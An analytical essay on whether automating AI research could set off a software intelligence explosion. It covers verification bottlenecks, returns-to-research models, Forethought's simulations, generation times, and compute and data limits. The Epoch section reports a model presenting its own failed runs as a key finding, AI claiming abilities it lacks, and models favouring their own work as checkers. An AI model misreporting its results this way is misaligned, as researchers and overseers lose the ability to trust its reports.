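According to AISI, by late November 2026 AI agents were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judged results. Those jobs take few hours, so leaving them to people lowers the automated share only slightly, but much of the other work can't proceed until they are done.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that people kept these jobs partly because AI could not yet do them well enough, though habit or caution could also have played a part. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI's work on tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, by the standards applied to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Meeting 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over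 to AI.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An error like this does more harm than a crash, because the experiment appears to have worked and the next one may build on it.

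Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, again grading by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. No model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

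A score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work is automated. Hong and colleagues point out that a model might be passing the easier requirements, and that a person still has to find and fix every mistake. If finding the mistakes takes as long as doing the job, nearly finished work saves no time. Once a model's output is usually acceptable without correction, the saving can come all at once. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

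Epoch studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so these scores are indirect evidence about work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. But the models were weak at choosing and interpreting, the same work that AI companies had kept for people. Models also did poorly when Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training method.

### Guidance from outside the loop

Drexler thought people could keep their role without slowing the process. In section 24 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he separated research on the building blocks of AI, such as algorithms, designs and training methods, from the development of applications that act in the world. The research could run as a fast, self-reinforcing loop. Human concerns matter mainly in application development, where people decide what to build and whether to use it. People would guide the research loop from outside, without each round having to wait for them.

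This argument is convincing for setting goals, since a laboratory can decide once that it wants cheaper training and keep that goal for a thousand experiments. But a person or an AI system still has to check whether the result of each experiment is true.

If people check every result, their checking limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI takes no time, but checking a piece of its work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it would have taken. The speed-up is then the same as with AI that works ten times faster than a person and needs no checking, so the table for Amdahl's law applies again. The speed-up is 5.3 at 90% automation and 9.2 at 99%, and it can never exceed 10, even if AI does all the research.

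People could check less often. Suppose a hypothetical loop runs one round of experiments a day, each building on the last, and each round has a 5% chance of going wrong unnoticed and making everything after it worthless. If people inspect the work once a week and restart from the last good round, they get an average of 5.7 useful rounds out of seven, far more than if they had to approve each round at a weekly meeting. Drexler's arrangement works well at this speed. If the loop runs ten times faster but inspections stay weekly, 70 rounds yield about 18 useful ones, only about three times as many as before. At any speed, the loop can't average more than 19 useful rounds between inspections. Getting more progress than that would require more frequent inspections or more reliable rounds.

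Errors do less damage in real research, where one bad result seldom spoils everything after it. Still, work seems to be piling up at the testing stage in science more broadly. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Many of those hypotheses presumably need laboratories. AI researchers can run most of their tests on computers, so they should hit this limit later, but more ideas will still give them more results to judge.

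Chan and colleagues describe how AI could make research both easier and harder to check. It could help people check, and it leaves far more detailed records of its work than people do. But it also produces more to review, and researchers who no longer work with the code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. A company in a hurry could also stop checking. That would remove the delay, but some of the errors left in the work would cause further delays later.

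Having AI do the checking is the obvious way to remove this bottleneck, and for some work AI is already good enough. When a program has to pass fixed correctness tests and run faster, or when a computer can verify a proof, checking takes almost no effort and people don't need to be involved. Judging research is harder. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers can't be trusted on its own, and reviews that also examined the artifacts behind the papers exposed several kinds of failure. Owen and Bye's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious flaw in a checker that may be reviewing the work of a copy of itself.

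The checker can also apply the wrong standard. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, a perfect automated checker would have confirmed the agents' high score. Only a trial on production-scale models could show that the findings didn't transfer cleanly.

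## Feedback strength and diminishing returns

Even if AI did all the research and checked it flawlessly, progress might not keep getting faster. Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. This feedback speeds up research only if the supply of labour grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

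Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and progress keeps speeding up.

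### A model with two assumptions

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by the research labour it can supply from a fixed stock of chips. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an amount as useful as doubling their number. Let R be cumulative research, the total effort that people and AI have put into improving the software.

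The first assumption is that software rises as a power of cumulative research. In suitable units:

S = R^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling R multiplies S by four. The second assumption is that AI does all the research, so the research effort in any month is proportional to S.

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI also supplies twice as much research per month as it did during the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra labour gives:

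next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, the doublings get longer, and if r is above 1, they get shorter. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All doublings, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | no end |
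| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | no end |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | about 110 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | about 41 months |

There is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, so r has to fall below 1 eventually, and the formula can only describe the period before it does. Taken literally, the last row means that software becomes infinitely good within three and a half years, which nobody expects.

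Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

The power law is partly a guess. It makes sense if researchers find the easy ideas first and each idea improves software by some percentage, because steady progress then requires exponentially growing effort. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, falling by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But making more solar panels is different from doing more research, and Forethought considers the power law one of the more likely assumptions to be wrong in a way that overturns its analysis.

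### The threshold under partial automation

While people still do some of the research, effort grows more slowly than S. Suppose the number of human researchers stays fixed and effort grows only as S^a. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where AI can partly replace the remaining human work, a is the automated share. Effort then rises by a factor of 2^a with each doubling of software, and the formula becomes:

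next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − a)

The doublings get shorter only if a × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.5, for example, the automated share must be above two thirds. With AI doing 60% of the research, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the one before. At 70%, each takes about 2% less time, and at 100%, about 21% less. If r is below 1, even full automation doesn't make the doublings shorter.

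A gradual rise in automation can therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth without any jump in the technology. This fits Drexler's picture of automation without a starting point, but nobody would notice when the change happened, because the noise in any real measurement would hide a shift from doublings that each take 5% longer than the last to doublings that each take 2% less time.

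Hiring makes the threshold even harder to see. If new staff keep adding to research effort at a steady rate, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress from hiring alone by 1 ÷ (1 − a × r), as long as a × r stays below 1. The multiplier is 2 when a × r is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. A company whose automated share is rising could therefore see its research speed up greatly while still depending on new staff to sustain its progress.

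The threshold also moves if AI is a poor substitute for the work that people still do. The exponent on S then shrinks as AI gets faster, because human work accounts for a growing share of the delay, as in Amdahl's law. Acceleration that began at 70% automation would eventually stop unless the automated share kept rising.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because it relates software progress to research effort regardless of who does the research. The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022 while the number of researchers grew. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for this field was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

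Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the 1.4 figure and adjusts it for a case where AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows smarter models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
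| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple r and then divide it by more than three. Each is a reasonable guess, but the result is so close to 1 that small changes matter. For the step from 1.4 to 2.8, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2. If the other steps stay in proportion, 1.7 would have given a final r of about 1.0, the threshold, and 2.5 would have given about 1.5. Forethought accounts for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, from which it estimates a chance of about 60% that progress initially accelerates.

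More recent estimates are somewhat higher but no more certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The review has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

These figures also share some weaknesses. They measure research effort by the number of people who published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field used. They measure how cheaply developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply they can run one. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that came from having more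 chips. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise r.

### Simulating full automation

Even if r were known precisely, the size of the acceleration would still depend on how fast research runs when full automation begins and how much better the software can get. Forethought gave each of these a range, drew values at random and simulated what followed, with the stock of chips held constant.

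The simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. Forethought used several methods to estimate how much this would speed up software progress. Five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, which Forethought translated into roughly a 10-fold speed-up for software alone. When the researchers considered each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a speed-up of about 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Forethought chose a median of 8-fold and a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

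Estimating how far software is from its limits takes more guesswork. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does while learning over a lifetime. That would leave room for a gain of about 10⁴. But people aren't perfect learners, since they see little data and spend much of their time on irrelevant things. Allowing for this and for uncertainty in the other figures, Forethought puts the limits between six and 16 factors of ten away. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, so progress would stop accelerating and begin to slow fairly early.

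The simulation also allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With Forethought's median assumptions, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 23% faster, because they duplicate work and compete for the same chips. An exponent p, with a median of 0.3, represents this effect:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The threshold is still r = 1, but doubling times change more gradually on either side of it. If r is 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, instead of 71%.

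Forethought estimated a roughly 60% chance that the process would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These years are measured at the recent overall pace of progress, and about half of that progress came from growth in computing power. The simulation holds computing power fixed, so software must make about six years of progress at its own recent pace to equal three years of overall progress.

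The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. At the median value of 8, a constant pace would advance software by eight years in the first year, which counts as four years of overall progress. This passes the three-year mark without any acceleration. Making ten years of overall progress in one year usually requires acceleration, and limits distant enough for it to continue.

Forethought also simulated a gradual version, in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of fitting three years into one barely changed. But Forethought also started the gradual version with a higher r and more distant limits, on the grounds that it begins earlier, so the increase isn't good evidence that gradual automation makes the outcome more explosive.

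Forethought says it doesn't have much confidence in the specific numbers. I think the simulation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Its curves are smooth, so they leave out the possibility of a new kind of AI that makes the old limits irrelevant, or of a sudden end to progress from current methods.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

All the formulas so far assume that any improvement in software immediately produces more research. In practice, AI has to finish building a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

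The differences are greatest for growth towards a vertical asymptote, where a curve rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date, as in the 41-month example. Reaching an asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If every generation took at least a week, at most 52 would fit into a year, and their total gain would be finite however large each finite gain was.

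The time each generation takes also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding the same fixed amount to AI's ability each time is enough to produce an asymptote. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no asymptote even if ability grows a millionfold each time.

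The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the faster kind in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on, until computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The example assumes that engineers could eventually design, build and install a new generation of chips in minutes or less.

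Growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. It grows about 300-fold in a year, and its growth rate keeps rising, but it remains finite at every date. The simple model with a constant r above 1 can't produce this kind of growth. Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once the generation time has a minimum.

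Ord thinks feedback loops very likely have a minimum length. Some might take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools. But repeatedly improving one small part soon stops helping if the model itself stays the same. Better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

If each generation improves AI by a similar percentage, Ord expects the growth rate to rise while automation shortens the generations, then level off at a high rate once they can't get any shorter. Later, progress would slow as AI approached whatever limits apply. Before then, progress would be worryingly fast even without an asymptote. If automation made everything happen only ten times faster, a decade of progress would still fit into a year.

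Ord's argument also implies that early measurements are less informative. An asymptote depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so returns measured over a few years can't confirm one or rule it out. Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter.

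### Retraining

A generation often includes a training run, which takes about three months for a leading model. Improving the software probably takes longer at present, but automation would speed it up. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, thousands of fast AI researchers might spend much of their time improving a model they couldn't use yet. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that waiting for new runs would delay the acceleration but probably not prevent it.

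This is because developers can use better software to shorten training. In Forethought's median case without retraining, software has to double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. A sixth doubling would let developers train an equally capable model with half the computing, and therefore in half the time. The whole cycle then runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace without retraining, developers need two with it.

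A separate calculation by Forethought suggests much longer delays. It models an explosion that begins with training runs of a fixed length and in which the AI is continuously retrained as algorithms improve. The table shows the time until the modelled software level becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
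|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The 20% estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up, while the table assumes that full automation arrives when runs are still long. Retraining therefore slows a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one. If AI takes over research task by task, as Drexler expected, companies have more time and more reason to shorten their runs before the last task is automated, which could make the final stage faster.

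Both calculations let the training time keep falling, so Ord's minimum becomes important. Ten halvings would reduce a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours, but the steps that chips can't perform in parallel might prevent further reductions well before that. Developers can also improve a model without starting again, through further training, better instructions or better tools. How much this would help depends on what the model lacks. Better tools could make it more productive within days, but if it could learn an essential research skill only through a full training run, thinking faster between runs wouldn't teach it that skill.

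### How close research was to the threshold

By September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Their threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, where AI can keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An explosion driven by software requires this acceleration, but the acceleration could also end after a modest gain.

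The judgement rests on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July paper by nine economists. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them described its numerical estimates as very loose and a first draft. They were least sure how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is the link the argument depends on most. They listed several ways in which acceleration could fizzle out, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

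The simple threshold of a × r = 1 gives a similarly uncertain answer. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, AI needs to do between 53% and 83% of the research for feedback to sustain itself. If only the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude led in August counts as automated, r would have to be almost 4. If all the work Claude helped with counts, an r of about 1.1 would be enough. The true automated share is somewhere between these two, and so are most estimates of the threshold.

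Progress after crossing the threshold might also vary widely in speed. Chan and colleagues calculated that if AI did all the research, r stayed near its estimated values and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace in about a year and a half. They started from a software doubling time of 4.5 months and had each doubling take 76% as long as the one before.

That calculation uses averaged estimates under which doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so extra researchers would make each other more productive. Forethought's median assumption is that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%, partly because the researchers would share a fixed supply of chips. If I use that assumption in the same calculation and keep r at about 1.4, which is above the threshold, reaching a tenfold pace takes around six years and about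 40 doublings of software.

The review's conclusions are also not independent of Forethought's, because two of its authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote Forethought's first report on the subject. They and their co-authors ask AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, so that outsiders can estimate r more accurately.

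## Computing power and data as limits on research

Forethought expected extra AI researchers to add little, partly because they would all share the same chips. Researchers can't reliably predict from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to use chips to train models with and without the change and compare the results. A workforce a thousand times larger might have a thousand times as many ideas, but on the same chips it could test no more of them than before unless it also found ways to run each test with less computing power.

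AI systems that do research need chips, and so do experiments, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in about six months.

### The ceiling on progress

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour, K the computing power available for experiments and Y the pace of software progress:

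Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on labour, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). L and K both start at 1, so Y starts at 1 too.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As L grows, L^ρ then shrinks towards zero and only the computing term is left. If K stays at 1, the most that unlimited labour can achieve is:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would only double the pace of progress. When ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32.

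| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The second row is close to an estimate for workers and machinery in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that a lack of computing power would probably not block an explosion in its early stages.

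"Early" is a little too generous, because at 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2. Forethought began its simulation with a 900-fold increase in labour, for which it chose a median speed-up of eightfold. For the same increase, the formula gives a speed-up of about tenfold if ρ is −0.2, but less than fivefold if AI research resembles manufacturing.

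The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to computing, which Forethought assumed to be 0.5. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put it at about two thirds, which would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

A fixed supply of computing can stop progress from accelerating even when there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9, set σ at 1 and counted computing as an input in a calculation based on the growth of AI companies. If labour grows while computing stays fixed, only a third of the research input, by weight, is growing. This cuts the effective returns to about a third, below the threshold of 1.

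In practice, K isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an October 2026 finding that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months. The ceiling rises in proportion to the share of this new capacity that goes to experiments.

### Estimates from AI companies

Since factories may be a poor guide to AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated headcount, pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research.

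The calculation relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose computing gets cheaper relative to staff. If computing is a good substitute for staff, a company will buy so much more of it that its share of the budget rises, which means σ is above 1. If the company needs both in fixed proportions, it will buy only slightly more computing and that share will fall, which means σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, in two ways. The first counts raw computing power, which assumes that an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as the leading models grow. It gave σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and computing are good substitutes and that limited computing puts no ceiling on research. The second assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, so it divides a company's research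 computing by its training computing to find how many it could run. It gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because raw computing became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Suppose arithmetic becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, but the leading models take 100 times as much arithmetic to train. A frontier-sized experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. In the first version, that money was going to something that was getting cheaper, which would make sense if computing could replace staff. In the second, it was going to something that was getting more expensive, as would happen if companies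 couldn't do without it.

The conditions for acceleration differ greatly between the versions. If σ is above 1, acceleration depends on the returns to research, as in the earlier models. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if new ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of human researchers would set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

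Whitfill and Wu point out that the first version has better data behind it. But if raw computing were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. I think this is a good reason to doubt the first version but a weak reason to believe the second, which also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore the same in every observation, and the estimate depends on how headcount changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

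Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, with the rest going to experiments. The other data are also rough, because headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in the pay data with job adverts and salary websites.

The second version gave a σ near or below zero in every check they ran. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold. A σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300, which is high enough to make little difference until late in a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings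 inconclusive.

### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Forethought's main reply is that progress depends on the number of useful experiments, and researchers can run more of those on the same chips, for example by making each experiment smaller. Developers already use much smaller training runs to predict how large models will perform, and a larger research workforce might learn to do this with even smaller runs.

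Some historical evidence supports this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to the main training stage that were used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Among the improvements that used significant resources, computing requirements doubled each year. Computing for leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over a similar period, so even these improvements needed less computing relative to those runs as time went on.

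The catalogue can't show how often small experiments mislead, however, because every improvement in it ended up in a large model. It leaves out ideas that looked good in small tests and then failed, as well as ideas that researchers dropped because they looked unimpressive in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the dropped ideas could matter. In that evidence, better algorithms for the main training stage raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big models but fairly small gains in small ones, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have passed over it.

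Choosing experiments better can also save computing power. More capable researchers could design more informative tests, drop bad ideas earlier and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. AI shows signs of improving at this. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had managed 50%. But the gain from better choices is limited. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect choices would raise the yield at most tenfold, unless the improvements got bigger.

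The gains from automating research might well be bigger than economic estimates of σ imply, because those estimates mostly measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times faster. This is only a small group's guess, but it suggests that ability matters far more than headcount.

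Finally, more efficient algorithms free up computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. L and K in the production function both double, so Y doubles and the ceiling disappears. This also weakens Ho and Whitfill's result, because the research input they held fixed would grow.

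Whether more efficient algorithms ease the computing bottleneck depends on how a company uses the gain. Suppose it has enough computing power for 50 experiments, each using 1% as much as its largest training run, and its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If it keeps building models of the same ability, each experiment needs half as much computing and it can run 100. But if it trains a better model with the same amount of computing, and each experiment must still use 1% as much as that training run, it can still run only 50. Chan and colleagues point out that in Whitfill and Wu's second version, efficiency gains therefore don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. A company could alternate between running many small experiments while its largest model stays the same and training a much better model, provided that the lessons from the experiments carried over to the better model.

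Some efficiency gains also run out quickly. If code already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, research can at most double its speed.

Forethought also makes an argument from history. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is evidence against an elasticity close to zero, but it isn't decisive, because what matters to a company is how many such experiments it can run itself. A fast-growing company could keep that number steady by buying chips as quickly as its models grew. The shortage would then appear only when the company could no longer get more chips, which is the situation that a software-only explosion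 assumes.

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite these bottlenecks, software improvements alone could be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. I give more weight to the replies to the bottleneck argument for the first tenfold increase in labour than for the last, because even a strong bottleneck leaves room for some gain at first.

### Testing whether experiments must grow

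A direct test would try a set of proposed improvements on models of many sizes, up to the largest, to find the smallest experiment that reliably identifies the improvements that work at the frontier. If the size of that experiment stays the same when frontier training runs become ten times larger, experiments don't have to grow. If it also becomes ten times larger, Whitfill and Wu's second version is close to the truth. A result in between, such as a doubling, is quite possible.

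Ho and Whitfill call for scaling studies and for experiments with randomised computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, but admit that this would be expensive. More cheaply, they suggest, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

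The survey would help to show how much weight to give each input, but it could hardly detect a ceiling on progress. With α at 0.5, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.33 if ρ is −1, by 1.40 if it is −0.2 and by 1.41 if it is 0. No manager could tell these apart, even though adding labour alone could multiply progress by at most 2 in the first case, by at most 32 in the second and without limit in the third. With 100 times the labour, the multiples are about 2, 6 and 10, which an experiment might distinguish. Few companies could multiply a human team by 100, but they could do so with AI agents, so an experiment with AI labour would be much more informative than the survey.

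Companies already have records of how much computing they spend on experiments of each size and which experiments led to improvements they kept. If the useful experiments have grown in step with the largest models for several years, that would be evidence that computing power limits research. The evidence would be weaker for a company with plenty of chips, which might run large experiments even when smaller ones would be enough.

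Companies may also need larger training runs to benefit from better algorithms, even if small experiments are enough to discover them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms improve a model only up to a level set by the computing power used to train it. At that level, automated researchers could keep making discoveries, but their models would stop improving until the company had more chips. Measuring the gain from the same algorithms at several scales would show how close reality is to this case.

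Economic models do not yet adequately address these questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) considers when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves a full account of computing's roles to future research.

### Data for research skills

Data is a third input, and adding chips doesn't automatically provide more of it. Models have learned mainly from internet text and examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for models that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this limit by training models on their own solutions that pass an automatic check.

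Data may also account for more past progress than the models usually assume. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. They think filtering internet text probably gives a one-time gain, while data for later stages of training may be easier to expand and automate. If so, how quickly AI can produce good data would partly determine the returns to research, as well as being a separate limit on it.

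Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement among researchers in 2026 about whether companies could buy or generate data on research skills fast enough. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from far less data. Human learning suggests this is possible, since a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He also expects money to solve much of the problem, saying, "The market economy will find a way." AI companies were already spending billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their computing.

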